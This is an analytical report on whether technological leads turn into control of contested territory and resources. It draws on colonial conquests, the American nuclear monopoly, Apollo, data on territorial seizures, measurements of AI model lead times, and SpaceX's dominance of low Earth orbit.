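India shows why Hoffman does not think competition alone explains Europe's lead. Its rulers fought constantly and readily bought new weapons, but they struggled to raise taxes, so they spent too little to make many improvements of their own. China was at war for 56% of the years from 1500 to 1799, but for only 3% if we exclude wars against mounted nomads, against whom guns were long of little use. Japanese soldiers worked out how to keep up continuous musket fire about twenty years before Europeans did, but improvements stopped after the Tokugawa shoguns united Japan in the early seventeenth century and the wars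 ended.

Military productivity kept rising in Europe. A French infantryman's effective rate of fire rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750. The English navy's firepower, relative to the labour and capital on its ships, grew by 0.4% a year between 1588 and 1680, while productivity in most preindustrial industries grew by 0.1% a year or less.

Hoffman also explains why others found it hard to catch up. A rival can copy a weapon's design and still lack the people who know how to make it. In the eighteenth century a Swiss founder perfected a way of making more accurate cannons by boring them out of solid metal. When Spain, an ally of France, wanted the technique, he had to bring a whole team of skilled workers, and he obtained the right to punish any who quit. Moving such a team to India or China would have been much harder.

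J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, rejects much of this account. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the innovations historians associate with Europe's armies. Massed musketeers firing in volleys transformed battles in Europe, but hardly anyone used them overseas, where European forces were tiny. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and above all by deferring to powerful states.

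Events on the coasts of Asia and East Africa are good evidence for Sharman's argument. European ships could reach these coasts, but local rulers decided whether the Europeans could stay. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Chinese officials later let the Portuguese live in Macau and charged them rent. From 1641 Japan confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. In 1698 Omani forces captured the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa after a siege of nearly three years.

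Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) plays down even the empires of the nineteenth century. A review of the book in Asian Review of Books, also titled *Empires of the Weak*, quotes him as saying that these empires were often "essentially prestige projects" and that Europeans "didn't win in the end", because their empires fell. In a hostile German review, *Sharman, J.C.: Empires of the Weak*, Osterhammel (2020) replies that few specialists would now dispute that Europeans seldom won before 1800. He thinks the small size of their forces matters less than the stable colonial rule they eventually established.

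India after 1750 fits Hoffman's argument better, though the lead was as much financial as military. At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company's Robert Clive had about 3,000 men against about 50,000, but he had already arranged for Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's commanders, to change sides. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Hoffman argues that the Company could then raise money for war with less political difficulty than its rivals, and that it used the money to hire away their best officers and troops. With these forces, a private company came to rule much of India.

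### Steamboats, quinine and rifles in Africa

Europeans controlled little of the African interior in 1850, but by 1914 they had divided up almost the whole continent. The historian Daniel Headrick attributed much of this expansion to a few inventions in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). In *Power over Peoples* (2010), he paid more attention to the places where technology failed.

Steamboats could travel upstream as well as down, as LibreTexts' *Technology* explains, so Europeans could take them far inland. In 1832 the Scottish shipbuilder Macgregor Laird took two steamers up the Niger, but only nine of the 48 Europeans on the expedition survived, and most of the others died of fever. A larger British expedition in 1841 lost roughly a third of its Europeans.

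Quinine, a drug made from the bark of a South American tree, allowed Europeans to stay in malarial regions. LibreTexts dates the discovery that daily doses prevent malaria to 1841, but the convincing demonstration came in 1854, when the steamer *Pleiad* spent nearly four months on the Niger with a crew who took quinine regularly, and none of the Europeans died. Colonial governments could then keep soldiers and officials in places where most of their predecessors would have died within a few years.

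Guns helped mainly with exclusion, and Europe's lead in them was fairly recent. Until the 1830s the British Army used a musket similar to the one it had carried at the battle of Blenheim in 1704, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*. Breech-loading rifles appeared in the 1860s, according to CCCOnline's *Technology*. A soldier could load one from the rear while lying down and fire it several times as fast as a musket. The Maxim gun, invented in 1884, fired about ten rounds a second.

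Historians' estimates of the forces in four battles show how much these weapons could achieve, and when they were not enough.

| Battle | European-led force | African force | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | About 1,700, with breech-loading rifles | About 20,000 Zulus, mostly with spears | Zulu kingdom |
| Adwa, 1896 | About 17,700, with rifles and 56 artillery pieces | About 100,000 Ethiopians, most with firearms | Ethiopia |
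| Bida, 1897 | 539, with Maxim guns and artillery | About 30,000, many of them cavalry | Royal Niger Company |
| Omdurman, 1898 | About 25,000, with Maxim guns, artillery and gunboats | About 50,000, mostly with spears and swords | Britain and Egypt |

At Omdurman, in Sudan, the Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 11,000 men and lost 48. The army depended on a railway that British engineers had built across the desert to carry supplies and gunboats. It also depended on local recruits, as the Royal Niger Company had at Bida. About two thirds of the army at Omdurman was Egyptian or Sudanese, and only 32 of the company's men at Bida were Europeans.

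European governments mostly accepted one another's claims in Africa because of treaties, under rules such as the Berlin Act's standard for occupying coasts, and not because of these tools. The tools didn't make Africans accept colonial rule either. Many went on resisting, and most of the colonies were independent by the end of the 1960s.

### Why Italy lost at Adwa

Italy occupied the Red Sea port of Massawa in 1885 and built a colony in Eritrea. In 1889 it signed a treaty with Menelik II of Ethiopia. The Italian text made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, but the Amharic text did not, and Menelik rejected the Italian reading. He had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments. Italy had supplied some of these weapons while it still hoped to use him as a client.

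By February 1896 both armies were short of food, and the Italian government was pressing its commander, Oreste Baratieri, to attack. He advanced overnight with poor maps, and his brigades lost touch with one another. On 1 March the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. They killed about 6,000 of the 17,700 soldiers on the Italian side, many of them Eritrean, and captured all the artillery. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence, though it kept Eritrea.

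Italy established a presence on the edge of the highlands but failed to exclude Ethiopia from the rest because it had lost most of its lead in weapons. Firearms spread quickly because they were for sale and a soldier could learn to use a rifle much faster than a country could learn to make one. Menelik also had unusual advantages. He could feed and command an army of 100,000, and his rivals within Ethiopia joined him instead of siding with the Italians, whereas many of the Aztecs' rivals in Mexico had sided with Cortés.

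A technological leader can lose a battle and still win later if it is willing to commit more forces. After its defeat at Isandlwana, Britain sent reinforcements and defeated the Zulu kingdom within six months. In Algeria, France needed about 100,000 soldiers by the mid-1840s, close to a third of its army, to defeat opponents who avoided large battles. After Italy's defeat at Adwa, its government fell and the next one made peace. Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935 with hundreds of thousands of troops, aircraft and poison gas. It took the capital the following year, and Britain and France recognised the conquest in 1938. But British, Ethiopian and other Allied forces drove the Italians out in 1941.

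### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, only the United States had nuclear weapons. During those four years Soviet-backed communists consolidated their control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and in February 1948 they took power in Czechoslovakia.

The American nuclear lead rested on physics, industry and about $2 billion of wartime spending, and it enabled the United States to destroy cities from the air. But it did not establish an American military presence in Warsaw or Budapest, where the Soviet army had arrived first, and the United States was meanwhile sending most of its own army home. A nuclear attack could have denied territory to the Soviet Union, but only by killing many of the people Washington wanted to free.

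The American atomic threat was also weaker than it looked. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and the Soviet army might have answered an attack by invading Western Europe. When the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none could carry atomic bombs. It stayed in the city by flying in food and coal. The atomic monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, though nobody can be sure of his reasons.

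Powell's model implies that the United States had a motive to attack before the Soviet Union caught up. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. President Truman's government decided against a preventive war, and it also thought it had more time than it did. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy.

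The monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system far better than any rival's at cyberattacks or controlling drones might have the same weakness, because the ability to do damage from a distance does not give anyone control on the ground.

### Apollo

The United States had an even clearer lead on the Moon. It landed six crews there between July 1969 and December 1972. The Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket failed in all four of its test launches. During those three and a half years, no other country could have contested a crewed American base there.

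Apollo enabled the United States to land people on the Moon, but the country then gave up on maintaining a presence there. It never built a lunar base because the government did not want to pay for one. The longest stay on the Moon lasted about 75 hours. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4% in 1966 and fell to about 1% by the mid-1970s. In 1970 the agency cancelled the last three planned landings.

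Part of the explanation may be that the United States was competing for glory. Hoffman compares the race to the Moon with the wars of early modern kings, who spent heavily to win it. A country earns glory by arriving first and does not need to stay to keep it. In 1969 the Moon had nothing worth the cost of bringing home. The astronauts were also far from any source of food, water or labour, whereas Cortés's men could live on what Mexican farmers grew.

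The United States has kept a station at the South Pole for decades without owning the land, so its inability to own the Apollo landing sites does not explain why it left the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty already ruled out ownership, and in 1969 Congress declared that planting the flag was not a claim of sovereignty. Supplying a polar station by aircraft is far cheaper than supplying a lunar one by rocket, and there has been steady scientific work to do at the Pole. In 2011 NASA asked later missions to keep their distance from the Apollo sites, but its guidelines do not bind other countries.

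### Why famous conquests mislead

Cortés is famous because he succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez and Hernando de Soto had much the same weapons, horses and experience as Cortés and Pizarro, but both failed in North America. Narváez, who had earlier been sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. De Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, searched for three years for another empire like Peru, and died beside the Mississippi in 1542. About half of his men made it to Mexico.

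When asked at a talk about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He was less sure about the rest of the world. He denies having picked his cases to fit. Three men from one small region conquered large territories within a few decades, and he had predicted a third before he had heard of Albuquerque. This is fair evidence that Spain and Portugal had some advantage, but weak evidence of how often that advantage led to conquest. If 30 expeditions each had a 10% chance of conquering an empire, about three would succeed, and someone who studied only those three would think success was almost certain.

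Pizarro knew what Cortés had done and used a similar plan, so their successes are not two independent tests of what a small force can do.

Hindsight also affects how historians judge who was ahead. Kokotajlo infers that the conquistadors were cunning partly from their victory. If Narváez had captured Cortés in 1520, Cortés's decision to hold an emperor hostage in a city of 200,000 people might look reckless. People could similarly misjudge AI by crediting a country's AI for a success that came from its allies or its budget.

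Whether a conquest counts as a success can depend on when it is judged. In 1938, Spain's conquest of Mexico and Italy's conquest of Ethiopia might both have looked successful, but Spanish rule lasted three centuries and Italian rule lasted five years. Sharman treats the European empires of the nineteenth century as a brief episode. Osterhammel objects that people in the Global South would not see them that way. Thirty years of control may be as useful to a mining company as permanent control.

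It helps to include failures such as Adwa and Apollo, but historians remember those for their outcomes too. Estimating how often a technological lead results in territorial gain requires a list of leads compiled without regard to their outcomes, including the many that nobody used to take anything.

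## Statistics on seized territory and on how long technological leads last

Political scientists have listed the territory that states seized or tried to seize over the past century, and other researchers have measured how long new technology takes to spread from its leader to everyone else. But nobody has compiled a list of technological leads that became control over territory or resources.

### Taking land and demanding it

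Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, found that states seldom gain territory through threats, although scholars of international crises have mostly studied threats. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized land by fait accompli, and only 13 in which a publicly declared threat made another state give land up. Seizures therefore made up about nine in ten of these gains.

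In 2014 Russia occupied Crimea, gambling that this would not start a war, rather than threatening to attack Ukraine unless it handed the peninsula over. Taking territory by threat is rarer, but the Soviet Union did it in June 1940, when it sent Romania an ultimatum and Romania gave up Bessarabia.

The ratio depends partly on the coding rules. The conquest of a whole state does not count as a fait accompli, because no government is left to decide how to respond. Only public threats count, which leaves out private ones and land that changed hands because everyone knew who would win a war. Both figures count only successes, so they do not show which method works more often. If states had made 15 public threats and 200 attempts at seizure, for example, threats would have worked 87% of the time and seizures 56%.

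Seizures also do not always last. Argentina took the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and lost them ten weeks later. In July 2002 Morocco put a few men on Perejil, an uninhabited islet off its coast that Spain also claims, and Spanish commandos removed them within a week. Governments that lose land to a fait accompli show restraint in only about a third of cases, and most attempts to reverse a seizure succeed.

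### Fewer invasions, smaller seizures

These counts seem to conflict with the common view that conquest has nearly died out. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, Zacher (2001) described growing respect for the rule that states should not use force to change borders. About 80% of the territorial wars he counted between 1648 and 1945 redistributed some land, compared with 30% (12 of 40) between 1946 and 2000. He found no major success in taking territory after 1976. Zacher attributed the change partly to liberal democratic values, but also to governments' growing fear that territorial wars would spread and to the declining value of land compared with trade.

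*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) used broader data and found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, while attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it. They have increasingly picked places with few people and no garrison, and seizures of such small places have not declined. China's artificial islands in the South China Sea are a recent example of this strategy. Altman's latest data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*.

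The two sets of figures are compatible because they count different things. Zacher's figures include wars that move no border, while only Altman's include cases such as a platoon occupying an empty island without a fight. But Zacher and Altman disagree about the cause. If states had come to believe that taking territory by force was wrong, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. Altman concludes that states are avoiding wars, and that conquest has changed as a result.

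Others doubt Zacher's account for different reasons. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, notes that peace treaties and declarations of war have also declined or disappeared, which a rule about borders does not explain well. He argues that war itself has lost its legitimacy. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, disputes Zacher's dating and finds similar restraint among nineteenth-century imperial powers.

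This disagreement affects predictions about AI. If states refrain from seizing territory because they accept a rule against it, a state with better drones would still hesitate to take its neighbour's island. But if they mainly fear war, any technology that made a seizure quicker and less bloody would weaken their restraint. Altman's evidence favours the second view, since the seizures that persisted were the ones least likely to start a war, but it is not conclusive because small seizures might have become even more common without the rule.

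Other governments deter conquest less than the law suggests. *International Responses to Territorial Conquest*, a 2009 paper covering conquests since the Second World War, found that most drew no international condemnation and that open acceptance was as common as condemnation. The paper concludes that fear of condemnation probably plays little part in decisions to conquer. It predates the seizure of Crimea, which Russia kept even after 100 states voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine's borders and 11 voted against. Governments that stay silent about a conquest have not necessarily recognised it, and O'Mahoney finds that states often do not recognise the results of recent wars as legal.

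### What the counts imply for empty places

In his doctoral thesis, *Red Lines and Faits Accomplis in Interstate Coercion and Crisis* (2015), Altman found that two thirds of the seizures by fait accompli since 1918 targeted what he called grey areas. These were islands awkwardly placed between two countries, or land where the border was unclear. He argued that states are more likely to try to seize such places because doing so carries less risk of provoking a war.

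The Siachen Glacier, in the mountains of Kashmir, is a good example. The ceasefire line that India and Pakistan agreed in 1949 stopped short of it, and the text said only that the line continued "north to the glaciers". Nobody lived there and neither army had a garrison. On 13 April 1984 India flew soldiers by helicopter onto the passes above the glacier, days before Pakistani troops arrived to do the same. India still holds the heights, Pakistan still rejects India's claim, and the cold and avalanches have killed more soldiers than the fighting has. Of the five steps, India achieved reach, presence and exclusion, but never acceptance. It did so by moving first, without a great technological lead, since both armies had helicopters.

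A sunlit ridge on the Moon has much in common with Siachen. It has no residents or garrison, and nobody has agreed who may use it. The historical pattern therefore suggests that states would find such a place tempting, and that a rival who arrived second would probably protest without fighting. This is an extrapolation, though, because Altman's cases all involve land that at least one state considered its own, and most of it was close enough for ordinary soldiers to reach. A state that lands on the Moon takes an opportunity from its rivals rather than territory. They may therefore be less willing to fight over it, but they could also land nearby.

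It is less clear that states would seize the most valuable sites. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that neither the material value of a place nor the ethnicity of its people explains most seizures since 1945. They argue that states and officers often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that many attempts stem from military careers. If so, using AI to find minerals under a disputed island might change little. Cheap drones might matter more, because they would give ambitious officers more opportunities to act.

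None of these datasets isolates technology as a cause. Poor countries have seized land with infantry and trucks, as Eritrea did in May 1998 when it occupied the border town of Badme and started a two-year war with Ethiopia. Testing whether a technological lead makes seizure more likely would require measuring the technological gap between the two sides before each attempt, and also in all the disputed places that nobody tried to seize. No such dataset exists.

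### How long other technologies took to spread

A leader's opportunity lasts only until its rivals catch up. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated that the average country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Records of first use are patchy, so they inferred adoption dates from how widely each country used a technology in later years, adjusting for the country's income. Newer technologies spread much faster, with an average lag of only about 15 years for personal computers, compared with more than a century for steam and motor ships.

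These figures overstate how long a leader stays ahead, because they measure the time from invention to adoption in an average country. A lead lasts only until the nearest rival catches up, and that rival is usually rich and already working on something similar. The gaps between leaders and their nearest rivals have varied enormously.

| Technology | First state | Next state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
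| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | About 3 years |
| Atomic bomb test | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Astronauts on the Moon | United States, 1969 | None yet | More than 57 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | About 34 years |

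These are famous cases rather than a representative sample. The longest gap exists in large part because nobody else was willing to pay to follow the United States to the Moon, and it has little to do with secrecy or skill.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to explain such differences by arguing that an innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or requires an armed force to reorganise. Aircraft carriers do both, because a navy must pay for the ships and aircraft and promote pilots over officers who built their careers on battleships. Few navies have managed this, although everyone saw what carriers could do in the Second World War. Suicide bombing costs very little but disrupts organisations with settled habits. New groups copied it quickly, but older ones such as the Provisional IRA did not.

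In a 2018 article on the balance of power, Horowitz applied the same reasoning to AI. If militaries can adapt AI that companies develop for civilian customers, he expects it to spread quickly and the first mover to gain little. If useful military AI requires specialised research that few states can afford, the leaders could stay ahead longer. His theory also implies that a state with access to the best AI may still fail to benefit if its officers refuse to change how they work.

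Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become much harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the skills they needed. A modern combat aircraft is far more complex. The American F-4 of the late 1950s had about a thousand lines of software, and the F-35 has more than five million. As with the bored cannons of the eighteenth century, a stolen design is not enough without people who know how to build it. For example, Gilli and Gilli considered China's J-20, which initially had to use Russian engines, inferior to the American F-22 despite extensive Chinese spying.

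Parts of their article are now out of date. China now builds its own engines for the J-20, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft. But even if China has now caught up, doing so took decades, long enough for a leader to occupy a good deal of contested territory.

### How long leads in AI last

The measured leads in AI are much shorter. Researchers often compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. In January, Epoch had estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months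 since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The two comparisons overlap because many of the best open models are Chinese.

A lag in months comes from comparing dates. If an open model released in May gets a score that a closed model first reached in January, the open model is four months behind. The practical effect of a lag depends on the pace of progress. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 89 days, as METR estimated, a four-month lead lets the leader's AI complete tasks 2.6 times as long as its rival's AI can. A seven-month lead makes them 5.3 times as long. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the same leads would make them only 1.5 and 2 times as long.

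These figures may understate the true lead. They compare released models, and a company may use a better model internally for months before releasing it. A follower may also train its model to do well on the tests, so it scores close to the leader's but does worse on real work. And a rival with an equally good model but a tenth as many chips can run only about a tenth as many copies, so it gets much less work done.

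The lead could also become shorter or longer if companies changed how they release models. If the leader kept its best models secret, followers would have less to copy, which would weaken the objection that diffusion would stop one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. Outsiders would also find it harder to measure the gap.

### Scores, ships and robots

If both sides keep improving at the same pace, a four-month lead persists. After four months, the follower will match today's best model, but the leader will have a better one. Whether this lets the leader keep others away from a resource depends on the task.

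For some tasks, AI only needs to be good enough. Suppose landing safely on a lunar ridge requires navigation software of a certain quality. Once a rival's software is that good, it can land too, and further improvements to the leader's software don't stop it. Only the leader can land during its four-month lead, and only if it has a rocket and lander ready. If a navy ordered a patrol ship on the day it got a new AI model, its rivals would probably have an equivalent model before the ship was finished.

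In other tasks, one side's AI competes directly against the other's. In a cyberattack or a fight between drones, a four-month lead can benefit the leader for as long as it lasts. A short but steady lead may therefore help a side more in keeping rivals out of a place than in reaching it.

A lead in machines can outlast the technological lead that produced it, because ships, launchers and robots accumulate. Suppose a leader starts building a new type of autonomous ship in 2030, at ten a year, and its rival masters the design in 2034. The rival can now build equally good ships, but it is 40 behind. If it also builds ten a year, it never catches up. If it builds 15 a year, it catches up in 2042, so a four-year lead in technology has become a 12-year lead in fleet size. The delay is much shorter for software, because a company can copy a finished model onto any suitable computer within hours.

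A lead in hardware can last for years even when everyone can see the technology working. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and no other company did so until Blue Origin almost ten years later. Blue Origin first had to design engines, build a factory and get a very large rocket into orbit.

The country with the best AI models may also be behind in industrial robots. China installed about 295,000 of them in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, more than the rest of the world combined and almost nine times as many as the United States. Most were fixed factory arms, which cannot hold a reef or mine the seabed. But a country with many of them can probably build drones and ships faster. In a dispute near China's coast, faster production could easily matter more than being seven months behind in AI.

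### Being first and using it widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide adoption of a technology matters more than being first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which improve work in many industries but take decades to spread. In his account, the countries that gained most were those that used these technologies across the whole economy, whether or not they had invented them.

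In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted across many industries because the country trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and some computer chips. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but American companies made wider use of computers and Japan fell back. In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding found that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. He concluded that people who judge China by its best laboratories overestimate its power.

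Ding and Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity changed almost everything armies and navies did, from communicating to making weapons, but the effects took decades to appear. If AI follows the same path, a lead of a few months in the best model will matter less than whether a country can use AI at all in its shipyards, mines and supply depots.

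Ding's evidence comes from a few countries over long periods, and his main subject is economic growth, not territory. A state could take a grey area with a handful of soldiers or a single lander, even if few of its factories use AI. Keeping a base supplied for 30 years is closer to what he describes, because it depends on hundreds of ordinary suppliers as well as on the laboratory that built the best model.

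## Satellite constellations and control of Earth orbit

A technological lead has so far produced more presence in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, than in any other place nobody owns. On 25 November 2026, the American company SpaceX had just over 11,000 Starlink internet satellites in space, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). That was roughly 65% of the approximately 17,000 satellites in orbit. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Quietly Admits to a Threat It Helped Create, and Can't Stop* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 75%, taken from SpaceX's share prospectus, which counted only active satellites that can manoeuvre. OneWeb, a rival network owned by the French operator Eutelsat, has a little over 600 satellites, according to Outlook Business.

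### How states share orbits and frequencies

No international body assigns low orbits, but the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) registers the radio frequencies satellites use. A satellite is of little use if other signals drown out its own, so registering frequencies earlier indirectly gives an operator priority in orbit.

Only governments can file with the ITU, so a company's government submits the planned frequencies, orbits and number of satellites for it. The filing date sets the priority, and a government that files later must coordinate with those that filed earlier. In practice, engineers from the two operators work out how much their signals would interfere and agree on limits, such as on power or where antennas may point. The earlier filer has to negotiate, but it does not have to accept harmful interference.

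Filing is cheap compared with building satellites, so governments have filed for networks that may never be built. In 2021 Rwanda, which has no rockets, filed for more than 300,000 satellites. Zhang (2022) explains in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* that an operator has seven years to bring a filing into use and can do so with a single satellite in one orbital plane. Until 2019, that one satellite could secure frequencies for thousands of others.

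Governments then added deadlines for the main broadband frequencies. Once the first seven years end, an operator has two years to put 10% of its constellation in orbit, five years to reach 50% and seven years to complete it. ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* describes the aim as keeping the register close to what is in orbit and preventing operators from hoarding spectrum. An operator that falls behind loses rights in proportion to its shortfall, as SpaceNews reported when governments adopted the rule. An operator that had filed for 10,000 satellites and had 500 in orbit at the first deadline, instead of the required 1,000, would keep rights for 5,000.

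The deadlines stop a government from holding a place in the queue with paper alone, but they also favour whoever can launch fastest.

### From cheap launches to crowded shells

SpaceX's lead began with cheaper launches. NASA has put the cost of reaching orbit on the company's Falcon 9 rocket at about $2,700 per kilogram, compared with a historical average of $18,500. SpaceX lands its boosters and has flown one of them 34 times. In 2025 it launched 170 times and carried about 2,200 tonnes into orbit, much of it Starlink satellites. By May 2026 it had launched 12,032 of them, and 10,413 were still in orbit, according to KeepTrack (2026).

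A company that launches this often can fill a shell, a set of orbits at about the same altitude, while its rivals are still building their first satellites. A shell's capacity is limited by how many satellites can move through it safely, so a full shell is still mostly empty space. In early 2026 SpaceX was moving more than 4,000 satellites from about 550 km down to 480 km, according to Mreža's *SpaceX-ov Starlink izbjegao je 300.000 sudara sa satelitima u 2025* ("SpaceX's Starlink avoided 300,000 collisions with satellites in 2025"). Spread evenly at that height, 4,000 satellites would each have an area larger than Greece, but each one travels at about 7.6 km a second and crosses the paths of thousands of others.

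Launching satellites also secured the frequencies. SpaceX put up enough of them to use the frequencies governments had filed for on its behalf, and later systems have to coordinate with it. This protection depends on dates rather than size, so SpaceX has been at a disadvantage where it came late. In April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, dismissed a SpaceX petition to change the rules for frequencies used by older satellite-phone companies (FCC (2026)). It judged that newcomers would interfere with the existing users. SpaceX had already agreed in 2025 to pay EchoStar about $17 billion for different frequencies, which gives some idea of how much early priority is worth.

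A latecomer needs extra engineering time, fuel and money. It must design its radio links around earlier systems. If its satellites cross Starlink's shells on the way to a higher orbit, SpaceX's usual arrangement makes the latecomer responsible for avoiding collisions well in advance and SpaceX responsible in the last hours. The latecomer may also have to buy launches from SpaceX, as OneWeb did after it lost access to Russian rockets following Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Amazon, which is building a network called Leo, has also bought SpaceX launches. In January 2026 it asked the FCC for two more years to launch half of its first 3,236 satellites, citing a shortage of rockets. The analysts Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026) conclude in *SpaceX IPO* that customers are growing more dependent on SpaceX and that barriers to competition are rising.

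### What automation contributes

Software keeps Starlink's satellites from colliding with other objects. SpaceX (2026) reported to the FCC that its satellites made 207,152 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to 31 May 2026, about 1,140 a day. They made 148,696 in the previous six months, bringing the twelve-month total to more than 355,000.

Operators upload the predicted paths of their satellites, and a US Space Force squadron compares these with one another and with radar tracks of debris. The squadron sends a warning when two objects will pass close together. A Starlink satellite's onboard system fires its thruster if the chance of a collision is above 3 in 10 million. Most operators wait until the chance reaches 1 in 10,000.

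The count has risen steeply since the six months to November 2024, when it was 50,666, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* reports that SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring in the following half-year, so part of the rise comes from the company's own caution. The number of manoeuvres is therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous orbit has become.

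Orbital traffic gets harder to manage faster than the number of satellites grows. Among n satellites, n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs could in principle collide, so doubling the number of satellites roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from about 50 million for 10,000 satellites to 200 million for 20,000. Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026) ("How Starlink dodges space junk") quotes Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an association for space safety, making this point.

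The formula overstates the problem for a single operator, which can space its own satellites so that they never meet. The difficult pairs are those with different owners. If 10,000 Starlink satellites share a region with 1,000 satellites belonging to others, there are 10 million such pairs, and if the others grow to 10,000, there are 100 million. An operator with a shell to itself has far fewer of these pairs to monitor, so whatever its views on ownership, the first occupant has a practical reason to want no other operators there.

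Starlink's lead is due far more to cheap launches than to this automated steering software. If people had to plan every manoeuvre and each took an hour, SpaceX would need about 250 of them, at a cost of perhaps $50 million a year. Launching its 2025 cargo at the historical average price instead of Falcon 9's would have cost about $35 billion more. Both estimates are crude, and the first leaves out the many warnings that need checking but lead to no manoeuvre. Even if it is too low by a factor of ten, it is still far smaller than the saving on launches.

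Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) argues that operations in orbit now move too fast for human decision-makers. A large staff could probably still manage Starlink at its present size, but would have to ignore small collision risks. An automated manoeuvre uses little except fuel, so SpaceX can act on risks more than 300 times smaller than the usual threshold. This makes it workable to fly thousands of satellites close together.

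Not much of this is AI in the current sense. SpaceX's report describes predicted paths, probabilities and a fixed threshold, and doesn't mention machine learning. Self-landing boosters also depend on automation, but SpaceX was landing them years before today's AI models appeared.

Better software would not remove the remaining danger. In the half-year, SpaceX recorded 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce a risk as intended. In 19 of them the other object's predicted path was late, missing or wrong, and in three the website that delivers the warnings was down. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, told Space.com that a manoeuvre typically leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of collision. If that figure is taken literally, a million manoeuvres would carry a 63% chance of at least one collision. Infobae reports that Starlink could pass a million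 manoeuvres a year from 2030.

### A million data centres

AI plays a larger part in the satellites SpaceX wants to launch next. On 30 January 2026 the company asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centres for AI, a network it now calls Starmind. In its notice of the application, the FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX's description of the system as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. On 2 February SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. SpaceX would be occupying orbit to run AI, but it would still rely on its rockets to get there.

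SpaceX's plan drew more than 1,500 comments, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the plan, and that objectors warned of collisions, failed disposals and debris falling on people. The FCC approved it on 25 November.

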